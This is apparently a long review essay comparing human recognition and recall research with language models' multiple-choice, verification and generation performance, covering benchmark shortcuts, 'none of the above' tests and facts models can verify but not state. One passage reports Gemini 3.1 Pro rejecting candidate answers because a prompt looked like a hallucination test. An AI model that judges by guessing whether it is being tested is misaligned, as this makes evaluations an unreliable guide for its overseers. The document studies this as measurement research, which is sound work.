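For common names, the Tulving-Wiseman function predicts 58% in the second row, close to the actual figure. The 1.4% failure rate for unique names came from two cases, one student who missed Atatürk and another who missed Curie. Muter concluded that the results fitted generate-recognise theory well, provided the theory allowed for several entries per word.

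He also suggested that unique names are easier because almost any memory they bring back is enough to answer the question. This explanation doesn't require separate entries for each sense. Anything a student remembers about Kierkegaard is likely to suggest that he was famous. Many of their memories of people called Cooper will not, so a student who sees "Cooper" may think of a neighbour and move on.

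Nilsson, Law and Tulving replied in 1988 with evidence that people sometimes fail to recognise unique names they can recall. If so, recognition failure cannot be due only to words having several senses or names having several bearers. This may still be an important cause, given the large difference Muter found between two sets of names that students recognised equally often overall. Even under the revised generate-recognise theory, seeing the right answer does not guarantee access to what a person knows about it, and this is the point that matters most for the analogy.

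### From the item back to the cue

In Hanley's more specific account, a person who has learned TOOTH-ACHE as a unit may not find "ache" familiar enough to accept on its own. To recognise it, they have to retrieve the cue, "tooth", from the target, "ache". Recall goes from cue to target, and success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other. If the person instead memorised "ache" by itself, it may feel familiar without any retrieval, and then they should recognise it whenever they can recall it. Hanley uses this to explain the exceptions to the Tulving-Wiseman function, since a word and a two-digit number are hard to combine into a unit.

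Earlier work had found that people rarely failed to recognise a target if it led them back to its cue, but they may have retrieved the cue only after recognising the target. An experiment by Fisher (1979) provides better evidence, because he chose pairs according to how strongly the words were already associated in each direction. "Stork", for instance, suggests "baby" more readily than "baby" suggests "stork". A strong association from cue to target improved recall but not recognition, and a strong association from target to cue improved recognition but not recall. Hanley reports that he and a colleague replicated this in 1982. Direction also matters in language models, which can sometimes answer a question but not its reverse.

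Fisher's result does not rule out the rival account by Flexser and Tulving, in which a cue works when it overlaps enough with the stored memory. But that account does not clearly explain why the overlap should depend on the direction of the association, whereas backward retrieval predicts an effect of direction.

In *A simple model of recognition and recall memory* (2017), Srivastava and Vul extend the idea to recognition in general. They treat the list in an ordinary memory experiment as the cue. In recall, people work out which items go with the list, or p(item | list), while in recognition they work out which list goes with the item, or p(list | item). Experiments usually have many items and only one or two lists, so recognition has far fewer possible answers.

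One computer model of memory draws samples until it gets the same answer several times in a row, which takes longer when there are more possible answers. In 1,000 simulated attempts at each task, it succeeded at recognition 82% of the time and at recall 45% of the time. The other recall attempts ran out of time. In this model, recognition is usually easier because there are fewer possible answers, an explanation some psychologists had already given in the 1960s. The model also implies that an experimenter could make recall easier than recognition by using more cues than items.

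The same model predicts that people recognise rare words better than common ones. By Bayes' rule, p(list | item) equals p(item | list) × p(list) / p(item). People encounter common words in many places, which makes p(item) large, so seeing a common word is weak evidence that it was on this list. Recall does not involve dividing by p(item), so the model predicts no such advantage in recall. It does not explain why people often recall common words better than rare ones.

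To test the predicted reversal, Srivastava and Vul had 120 undergraduates study pairs of words from categories such as vegetables and occupations. Eighty saw five items with three cues in some parts of the experiment and three items with five cues in others. The other 40 saw seven items with two cues in some parts and two items with seven cues in others. During study, the students did not know which category would serve as the cue. In the recall test, they typed all the items that had appeared with a given cue. In the recognition test, they said whether a given item and cue had appeared together, and half had not. Srivastava and Vul scored both tests with d′, which takes false alarms into account. Recognition was better when there were more items than cues, and recall was better when there were more cues than items.

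A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, called the idea interesting and novel but complained that it described its procedures only minimally. One missing detail, whether students saw every possible pair, could change what the experiment means. The submitted paper gives the number of pairs studied as 14, which is also the most that two items and seven cues can form. If students saw all 14, both items went with every cue, and a student could get full marks for recall by typing the same two words each time, without remembering any of the pairings. The recognition test would still have tested the pairings, though it is unclear where the wrong ones would have come from. The reversal may be real, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

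### The corrected premise

If the reversal is real, it conflicts with Tulving's prediction. The recognition question named both the item and the cue, so students had everything the recall test gave them and more. They should have done at least as well on recognition as on recall, unless they relied on the item and neglected the cue. In that case, performance would depend on which cues people use as well as which ones the experimenter shows them.

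Verification is more like this kind of recognition test than like Tulving's list of second words. "Is Paris the capital of France?" contains both the original question and a candidate answer, so the model doesn't have to recognise "Paris" alone. The failures with ACHE and WATER therefore give little reason to expect a model to generate answers that it cannot verify.

These findings show that the first premise of the analogy, that people recognise more than they recall, is too broad. Standing's students recognised several times as many words as they recalled, but the recall test gave them no specific cues. A more accurate premise is that people recognise at least as much as they recall when the recognition test gives them cues at least as good as those in the recall test, and they use those cues.

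## What the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores measures

A multiple-choice question gives a model everything in the open-ended version, plus the options. By the corrected premise, a model that uses the options should do at least as well with them as without them. Models usually score higher with the options, often by 20 points or more. If the analogy explains this, the extra points come from answers that the model had stored but could not retrieve unaided. But they could also come from lucky guesses, clues in the wording of the options, reasoning backwards from the options, or strict marking of open-ended answers.

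### Perfect pickers, verifiers and generators

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare the tasks by imagining a solver for each that never makes a mistake:

- A perfect picker receives a question and a list that contains one right answer, and always picks that answer.
- A perfect verifier receives a question and one candidate answer, and says yes if the candidate is right and no if it is wrong.
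- A perfect generator receives only the question and always produces a right answer.

A perfect verifier can answer a multiple-choice question about the capital of France by checking Lyon, Geneva, Paris and Brussels in turn and picking the one it accepts. But a perfect picker cannot verify an answer, because it is only sure to be right when the list contains the right answer. If someone tries to check whether Lyon is the capital by offering it Lyon and Geneva, it may well pick Lyon simply because it has to pick something. Offering Lyon and Paris would show whether Lyon is correct, but only to someone who already knew that one of the two was the capital.

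If a question has only one right answer, a perfect generator can also verify a candidate by producing the answer and comparing the two, although it may need a way to tell whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. A perfect verifier could in principle generate the answer by checking every possible string of text until it accepted one, but the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. For such questions, picking an answer from a list requires the least ability and generating one requires the most. When a question has many right answers, producing one of them may be easier than judging an arbitrary candidate.

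These relations hold for any perfect solver, with or without a memory, so higher multiple-choice scores need not involve retrieval. But real models make mistakes at all three tasks.

### How far apart the three scores are

Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of several sizes on all three tasks: picking an option, verifying an answer and generating one. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions with ten options each, and from the hardest level of MATH, which has competition problems. Picking was much easier than the other two tasks. Verification and generation scores were close, though the smaller models were worse at verification. By their multiple-choice scores alone, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have almost mastered both benchmarks, but even the 32-billion-parameter models generated the right answer only about 60% of the time.

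This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that models verify better than they generate, because the verification test was strict. The model saw each option separately and got credit for a question only if it accepted the right answer and rejected every distractor. If its errors are independent, a model that judges each option with 95% accuracy will judge all ten correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

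Errors on the same question may not be independent. A model that believes a distractor will probably accept it and reject the right answer, so its mistakes will come in pairs. The table compares two imaginary models that both score 60% on the severe test. One makes independent errors, while the other judges every option correctly on 60% of questions and, on the rest, accepts one distractor and rejects the right answer.

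| | Independent errors | Paired errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten options judged correctly | 60% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 60% |
| Distractors rejected | 95% | 96% |
| Accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong candidates | 95% | 78% |
| The same, corrected for guessing | 90% | 56% |

If both models also generate the right answer 60% of the time, the model with independent errors has a verification advantage of 30 points, while the one with paired errors verifies slightly worse than it generates. A score that requires every option to be judged correctly doesn't distinguish these models. So the result doesn't show whether the Qwen models judged individual candidates more accurately than they generated answers.

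Similar average scores can also hide differences on individual questions. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B passed the verification test about 50% of the time and wrote the right answer about 52% of the time. Chandak and colleagues measured question-by-question agreement between the two results with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It was only 0.43, which implies that the results agreed on roughly 72% of questions. By the same arithmetic, the model passed the verification test but wrote a wrong answer on about 13% of all questions, and failed the test but wrote the right answer on about 15%.

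The second group only weakly resembles the people who wrote down "water" and then failed to recognise it. A model could fail the verification test by accepting one distractor, even if it also accepted the right answer. And a model that picks its words with some randomness will sometimes give inconsistent answers.

Multiple-choice results agreed even less with the written answers (π = 0.26). In 85% of the mismatches, the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer. An older way of running a multiple-choice test is to show the model only the question, calculate how likely it would be to write each option, and count the most likely one as its choice. With this method, agreement with the written answers was close to chance (π = 0.07).

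The last result bears on the idea that picking an answer is the same as generating one, only with fewer alternatives. If each answer had a single strength that the model used in both tasks, then when the model writes a correct answer, the option with the highest likelihood should usually be correct too. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the model reasons before it writes an answer, whereas the likelihoods are measured before any reasoning.

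### Answering without the question

Some of the information that helps a model pick an answer is unrelated to the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on options it had not seen in training.

| Benchmark | Chance | Score without the question | Corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
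| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro added wrong options to questions from MMLU, an older benchmark with four options per question. GPT-4 Turbo generated many of them. The additions lowered the score expected from guessing, but they made the right answers easier to spot. In one biology question, the right option is a much longer list of cell parts than any of the others. In a chemistry question, the right answer is "0" and all nine wrong options end in "J/K". TruthfulQA had a similar problem. Its original four options were cut to two after two researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well, but a trained model still scored 83% on the two-option version.

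These scores measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, or 14% after correction for guessing. A model that can also see the question may not need these clues. However, *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, an ICLR 2026 paper, found that standard ways of scoring a model's choices by their probability are vulnerable to superficial features of the options. It proposes scoring each choice by how much the question changes its probability.

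Stronger models can do well on the options alone without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. All did well above chance. GPT-5 did best on ARC, a set of school science questions, with 55.7%. Reasoning before answering improved the score in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer improved its score only slightly.

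Balepur and colleagues think that not all such success is cheating. They classified 180 samples of written reasoning from three models. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns, or guessed what the question had been and answered that. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time if it picked the right option and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. For MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

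This is good evidence that models often reach the right answer by inferring the question, though there are other explanations. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, which Balepur and colleagues cannot rule out, although none of the guesses matched the original wording exactly. A model's written reasoning can also differ from what determined its choice. In one of several checks, GPT-5 could predict a model's pick from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, but the researchers treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence".

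The analogy depends less on whether these strategies are fair than on whether they draw on a stored answer. A model that reconstructs the missing question is reasoning well, but it may be doing something quite different from recognition. Another model might pick "need energy to survive" because it knows this is true of living things. That model is using stored knowledge, even though it never saw the question. Subtracting a model's options-only score from its ordinary score therefore removes the contribution of some stored knowledge as well as that of the tricks.

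One ARC question asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, which releases heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only object that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle. This shortcut depends on comparing the options, so it would not help in verification, where the model sees only one candidate.

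### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

A model may also test the options against the question. Someone who cannot solve x³ + x = 30 can still try the options 2, 3, 4 and 5 and find that 3 works. This check requires calculation but no memory of the answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tried to measure how much models gain in such ways. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied what the model saw and when it could reason.

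| Format | What the model sees | When it reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options only | The options without the question | Before picking |
| Open-ended | The question without the options | Before answering |
| Ordinary multiple choice | The question and the options together | Before picking |
| Delayed options | The question, then the options | Before seeing the options |

In the last format, the model reasons about the question, then sees the options and must immediately reply with a single letter. Reasoning models, trained to write out long working before they answer, cannot do this, so most of them were given a version that let them reason again after seeing the options.

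The researchers' main measure, which they call exploitation, is

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy on the open-ended ("free-text") version, and k is the number of options. Suppose a model gets 90% of four-option questions right when it sees the options and 60% when it does not. Then E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20, or 20 points. If the model knew 60% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it would get 60% + 40%/4 = 70% with the options, and E is the further 20 points.

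Dividing E by (1 − 1/k) gives the multiple-choice score, corrected for guessing, minus the open-ended score, which here is 87% − 60%, or 27 points. The open-ended score also limits how large E can be. OpenAI's o3 scored 77% on the open-ended questions, so with four options its E could not have exceeded 17 points, even with a perfect multiple-choice score.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. Guessing explains some of this gap. A model that can answer half the questions unaided would gain 12.5 points by guessing among four options on the rest. But nearly every model gained more than guessing could explain. Among reasoning models, several smaller ones had the highest exploitation scores, partly because nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with the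 options, which left the larger ones less room to gain.

Models' multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their open-ended scores when they could reason only before seeing the options. A model that could recognise the right answer on sight might be expected to gain in this format too. This suggests much of the usual gain from multiple choice comes from reasoning about the options, by eliminating some or working backwards from others.

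But a single-letter reply is a poor test of recognition. A model that has just generated an argument for a wrong answer may then choose that answer. Some models also had trouble matching their own answers to the listed options. Raman and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B answered the open-ended question correctly and then picked a wrong option 67.5% of the time. If a model can fail to pick out an answer it has just written, a wrong choice doesn't show that it hadn't stored the correct answer.

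Harder distractors did not reliably stop models from answering from the options alone. Raman and colleagues compared models' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro when given only the options, correcting for guessing. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, but reasoning models still scored higher on it than other models did on MMLU.

### Near misses and strict marking

The gap between formats may also reflect how researchers mark open-ended answers. A model that writes a correct answer in an unexpected form may lose the point, but in multiple choice it would pick the matching option. Its higher multiple-choice score would then look like exploitation or recognition, even though the model produced the answer unaided.

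Raman and colleagues marked answers with a short program that compares numbers or algebraic expressions. To compare numbers, it rounds the official answer to as many decimal places as the model gave. If the official answer is 2.89, the program accepts 2.9 but rejects 2.887, because 2.89 to three places is 2.890. That rejection may well be wrong if the official answer was itself rounded. The researchers removed questions whose official answers the program could not process, but it may still have been unable to process some of the models' answers.

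They checked one part of this problem, which was whether a model that was right with the options and wrong without them had simply picked the option closest to its open-ended answer. This was true about 23% of the time for reasoning models, compared with 86% for Gemma-3-12B and 82% for Gemma-3-4B. So near misses might account for most of the gap in some small models but probably not in reasoning models.

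A near miss can be a real mistake rather than a marking error, as the chemistry question with the "0" option shows. It asks for the total change in entropy when a gas doubles its volume in a slow expansion. Gemma-3-27B calculated the change in the gas alone, about 2.88 J/K, and overlooked the equal and opposite change in its surroundings. When it saw the options, it made the same mistake and picked the closest one, 3.2 J/K. With different distractors, the same method could have led it to the right answer by luck. Anyone who saw only its choice of 3.2 J/K might have suspected an arithmetic error. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the ICML 2026 version of the Raman paper, reports that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about its actual mistake.

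Raman and colleagues also used a more generous score, which counted a question as right if the model either wrote the right answer or picked it in the delayed-options format. This rescues a model whose answer was right but badly formatted, as long as it could then find the matching option. They subtracted chance from this score, and subtracted the options-only score from ordinary multiple choice:

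E_QMC = (A_QMC − A_MC) − (A_S − 1/k)

In this formula, A_QMC is accuracy with the question and options together, A_MC now means accuracy with the options alone, and A_S is the generous score. If a model gets 85% with the question and options, 35% with the options alone and 65% on the generous score, then with four options E_QMC = 0.50 − 0.40, or 10 points. E_QMC was positive for all but one of the models tested this way, which included Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off for the final pick. Strict marking and clues in the options therefore do not explain the whole gap. The remainder could come from recognition or from working backwards, since both require the question and the options together.

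Scores also fall without the options when marking is lenient. Chandak and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with the official one, accepting paraphrases, more specific answers and numbers within 1%. Its verdicts agreed with human markers almost as well as the markers agreed with each other. The human markers also removed questions that made no sense without the options or had more than one right answer, which left 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Without the options, scores on these 126 questions fell by more than 20%, and the best models got 60%.

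If the gap is at least 20 percentage points, a model that scores 60% without the options scores at least 80% with them. Guessing among four options on the questions it missed would raise 60% to 70%, so luck could explain only about half of a 20-point gap.

### When the right answer is missing

Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" helps to separate verifying an answer from picking the most plausible one. If a question asks for the capital of France and offers Lyon, Geneva, Brussels and "none of the above", a person who knows that the capital is Paris should have no trouble, but a person who picks the most plausible city will get it wrong.

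*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposed that models answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option that seems least wrong. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, most of the models tested failed to choose it, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, made the same change to MMLU questions and tested 28 models, which they allowed to reason before answering. They report that scores dropped by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, the models ranked almost exactly as they had on the original questions.

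People have the same difficulty. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and others in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer, a drop of about a third, similar to Gemini's. The students answered different questions, so the figures show only that people and models err in the same direction. Eyewitnesses can make a related mistake by picking someone from a line-up when the culprit is not there.

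Tam and colleagues give different figures in different parts of their paper, but the drop was consistently much smaller in mathematics than in business ethics. They suggest that in mathematics a model calculates the answer first and then looks for it, so it can detect when the answer is missing, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options with one another. If they are right, the drop is smallest where answering a multiple-choice question is most like generating an answer and then matching it to an option.

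Some of the drop may come from unsuitable questions. For example, one asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and "an embryo" is a tempting answer once "a fetus" is removed from the list. The researchers tried to exclude such questions using GPT-4, but it agreed with a human on only 72% of a sample of 200.

Models may also reject every option too rarely, even when they have the knowledge to do so. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on examples that included "none of the above". It scored 57.7% when that was the right answer, compared with 28.5% for a version trained without such examples, and the two versions scored about the same on ordinary questions. But when "none of the above" was a distractor, it scored 54.7%, compared with 64.1% for the other version. We would expect these results if the training had mainly made the model more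 likely to reject the whole list. A low score on "none of the above" can therefore reflect a badly placed threshold for rejecting the options rather than missing knowledge.

Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with "none of the above". This removed the right answer in 25% of questions and a distractor in the rest. With the question hidden, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, compared with 30% for other models. The reasoning models' written reasoning suggests that they often took the missing question for a trick. With the question visible, DeepSeek-R1-70B chose "none of the above" on only 6% of questions where that option was wrong. Where it was right, the model chose it 58% of the time and a distractor the other 42%.

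The researchers say that most reasoning models behaved similarly, though their figures show exceptions. QwQ-32B, for example, chose the option on 36% of questions where it was right and 37% where it was wrong, so its choice carried almost no information.

DeepSeek-R1-70B's results suggest that some of its ordinary multiple-choice score comes from picking the best available option without being able to reject the others. This part of the score would probably not carry over to verification. It closely resembles forced-choice recognition in humans, where a partial memory is often enough to choose correctly.

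### People and models on the same questions

A direct comparison of format gaps requires people and models to answer the same questions in both formats. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built a set of medical questions with multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, all now several generations old. Without options, the models' scores fell by an average of 39.4 percentage points, compared with 22.3 points for people.

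Both groups did better with options, as the corrected premise predicts, but the two gaps may not measure the same thing. Blind guessing among four options can add at most 25 points, and it adds that much only for someone who knows none of the answers. The models' gap is well over 25 points, so guessing can't explain all of it. Guessing alone could explain the human gap, but only if people could answer no more than about one in nine questions without options. If they could answer half, guessing would account for 12.5 points and leave about 10 unexplained. For models that could answer half, it would leave about 27.

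The models may have had more knowledge that they could recognise but not produce, or they may have been better at using the options. Singh and colleagues tested this by hiding more and more of the question. With the whole question hidden, the models' multiple-choice scores were still 6.7 points above chance on average, and GPT-4o got 37.3%, while their open-ended scores were close to zero. Clues in the options alone therefore explain a modest part of the models' gap. The experiment leaves the rest unexplained, because hiding the question also prevents a model from checking each option against it.

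Neither multiple-choice nor open-ended scores show whether a model had stored the answer before it saw the options. To find out, researchers have to test the same fact in several ways, including whether the model can produce the answer from a different question or with a hint.

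## Facts that models can verify but not state

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained language models on new sentences and then tested their recognition and recall. After one exposure, almost all the models assigned a studied sentence a higher probability than an unfamiliar one nearly every time, but most needed three exposures before they could complete a studied sentence from its first half. As training continued on news articles, recall dropped sharply within about ten updates, while recognition held up much better.

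Orhan tested only whether models favoured sentences they had seen before. Later experiments test whether a model can judge a fact to be true when it cannot state it. That ability would better support the strong reading of the analogy.

### Invented facts

How often a real fact appeared in a model's training data is hard to find out, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One invented fact is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each fact. The test questions were not in the training data.

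The researchers used eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. They studied three phases of training:

1. **Learning.** The model trains on the invented facts, with a test after every pass through the sentences.
2. **Unrelated training.** A model that has learned the facts trains on about 1,000 sentences of real facts from Wikipedia.
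3. **Updating.** A model that has learned the facts trains on the same sentences with new answers in place of the old ones.

Their measure of generation is the average probability that the model gives the right answer y* to a question q:

U_G = E[P(y* | q)]

For verification, a share α of the candidates is wrong. The measure combines the probability of saying yes to the right answer with the probability of saying no to a wrong one, ỹ:

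U_V = E[(1 − α) P(yes | q, y*) + α P(no | q, ỹ)]

They then subtract what a model could score by always giving the same reply:

U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

When half the candidates are wrong, doubling U_V′ gives the score after correction for guessing, which is comparable with U_G.

In every family and at both sizes, verification developed before generation. For part of training, models verified well above chance while generating almost no right answers. This gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout training in the smallest Phi-4 model. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily without revealing the gap.

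During later, unrelated training, the models' ability to generate the answers collapsed. Their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. This is better evidence of hidden memory than the order of learning, because the models could once produce the answers. But the later training may have erased part of each memory, leaving only enough to recognise the answer.

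The wrong candidates were also easy to reject. Davidson and colleagues describe asking whether Hoibalbali cures a real disease, such as malaria. They avoided pairing it with another invented disease because that question would have no clear answer. So a model could do well by accepting any pair of invented names from its training sentences, even if it didn't remember which drug went with which disease. It would need to remember the specific pairing to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. Some of the early advantage may therefore come from familiarity with the names.

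### Accepting the old answer and the new one

After an update, the models generated the new answer and almost never the old one. But when Davidson and colleagues asked about each answer separately, the models accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state, and point out that no training sentence stated that the old answer was now wrong.

Accepting both answers is sometimes reasonable, since a disease, for example, can have two cures. When only one answer can be true, the result illustrates the difference between recognising a statement and verifying it. A model that treats a statement as true because it has seen it before will accept both answers, including the wrong one.

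The researchers looked for the same problem in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the United States. Only one song holds each position in a given week. The odds that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected a wrong song were about 40% lower if it had held the position in a nearby week than if it was another song from that week's top ten. The effect was largest for songs from one week before or after, and had faded by five weeks.

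These models may have stored several answers without keeping track of the dates, or remembered only roughly when each song reached each position. Either way, distractors that resemble the right answer make seeing it less helpful, as they do for a person choosing between "lantern" and "candle".

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models had learned, so they compared facts that receive different amounts of coverage. They used closing levels of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They kept wrong candidates close to the truth, for example by changing basketball scores by 1 to 10 points and index levels by no more than 2%.

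The results followed the same order as in the learning experiment. With very little coverage, models could neither generate nor verify the numbers. With more, they could verify many numbers that they could not generate, and with more still they could do both. Models tended to be further along in this sequence for recent events and widely reported ones. They never reached the last stage for lottery numbers from any year.

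GPT 5.4 gave the right score for about 50% of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, which makes 84% overall, or 68% after correction for guessing, a verification advantage of 18 points. If two people disagree about a score from that period and one of them is right, the model will accept only the right score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time, assuming it judges the two scores independently. In the remaining cases it will accept both or neither.

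The advantage almost disappears when averaged over all three subjects and all years. Davidson and colleagues compare generation with uncorrected verification scores and report gaps of 18 to 39 points, which tend to widen in smaller models. The verification scores in the table are corrected for guessing.

| Model | Generation | Verification | Verification, corrected | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
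| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% | +1 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% | −4 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | −22% | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% | −2 |

If GPT 5.4 verifies facts about some basketball games 18 points better than it generates them, but has almost no advantage on average, it must verify other facts worse than it generates them. So the advantage seems to be limited to facts that a model has partly learned. The smaller models do not have a larger advantage than the bigger ones after their scores are corrected for chance.

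A tendency to accept candidates may explain some of the poor verification. GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of correct candidates but also 36% of wrong ones. When the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, it generated no more correct answers but accepted more candidates of both kinds. GPT 5.4 mini, at medium effort, accepted 91% of correct candidates and 57% of wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no clear bias toward accepting or rejecting candidates.

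GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash made errors even on the index levels, where each was more than 90% accurate. They accepted the same false value 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that a value is correct than their individual accuracy suggests.

The lottery results are weaker evidence about memory. GPT 5.4 models often declined to give the winning numbers, so some of their failures to generate were refusals, while no model declined to verify the numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes judged candidates by guessing the purpose of the question. It once accepted the numbers because statements in such prompts are often accurate, and once rejected them because they looked like a test for hallucination.

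### Stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish facts that a model has never stored from those it has stored but cannot recall. They built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on the benchmark.

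- **Two questions test whether the model has "encoded" the fact.** The model sees the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the point where Paterson's name would appear, and has to continue it. In the other version, a question replaces the unfinished sentence.
- **Four questions test whether the model "knows" the fact.** Two direct questions, with different wording, ask for the bassist. Two reversed questions ask for the band that Paterson formed. None of them includes the article.
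- **Four multiple-choice questions** repeat the direct and reversed questions with four options each.

Models answered each question eight times and passed it if more than half of their gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of the first two questions, and as known if it passed all four in the next group.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively. Smaller models more often had not encoded a fact at all. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%.

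The encoding test is a form of cued recall. The start of the article is a very good cue, but the model still has to produce the name. The closest human parallel is Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, in which students recalled more words when their answer sheets listed the categories. In both cases, a better cue helps produce an answer that would otherwise seem to be missing. A long cue may also make the answer easier to guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to avoid answers that a model could guess from the article.

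Some of the gap comes from the scoring rules. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one question out of two, but knows it only if it passes four out of four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, whatever cues the question contained, and its results were independent, it would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%. Results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows that a large gap does not necessarily mean a large difference in cues.

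GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74%. About half of its recall failures occurred only on reversed questions, a quarter only on direct ones and a quarter on both, so it failed in both directions on only about 9% of the encoded facts.

Rare facts were harder for GPT-5 to recall, even when it had encoded them. It encoded 91% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 98% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 53% from the least-visited pages and 78% from the most-visited. A model that cannot answer a question about an obscure subject may therefore still have encoded the answer.

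In models trained to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about a fifth of those they had not encoded. With reasoning, GPT-5 improved by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reversed ones, which left a gap of only two points between the two kinds of question. Calderon and colleagues compare this to a person who recovers a word on the tip of the tongue by thinking about related things.

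The models might instead have worked out the answers from other facts. A model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so inference could produce the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this, but think recall is the simpler explanation because their questions need no chain of deductions. Alternatively, reasoning might let the model list candidate answers and check each one, as in generate-recognise theory. This is conjecture, since the results do not show how the models reached their answers.

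Davidson and colleagues found no such benefit when they increased reasoning effort, but they compared low effort with medium effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. The two groups also tested different facts. Thinking about a band may bring its members to mind, but a basketball score probably has fewer associations that would help with recalling it.

### Questions in reverse

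Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. They trained models on sentences about fictional celebrities, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. When they gave a model the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

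Calderon and colleagues found a milder version in much stronger models, and it appeared only when the models had to generate the answer. The table shows how often three models, answering without reasoning first, passed tests of facts they had encoded. The corrected column adjusts for guessing among four options.

| Model | Question | Generation | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected | Advantage |
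| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 83.0% | 86.0% | 81% | −2 |
| GPT-5 | Reversed | 74.0% | 90.7% | 88% | +14 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 85.9% | 85.1% | 80% | −6 |
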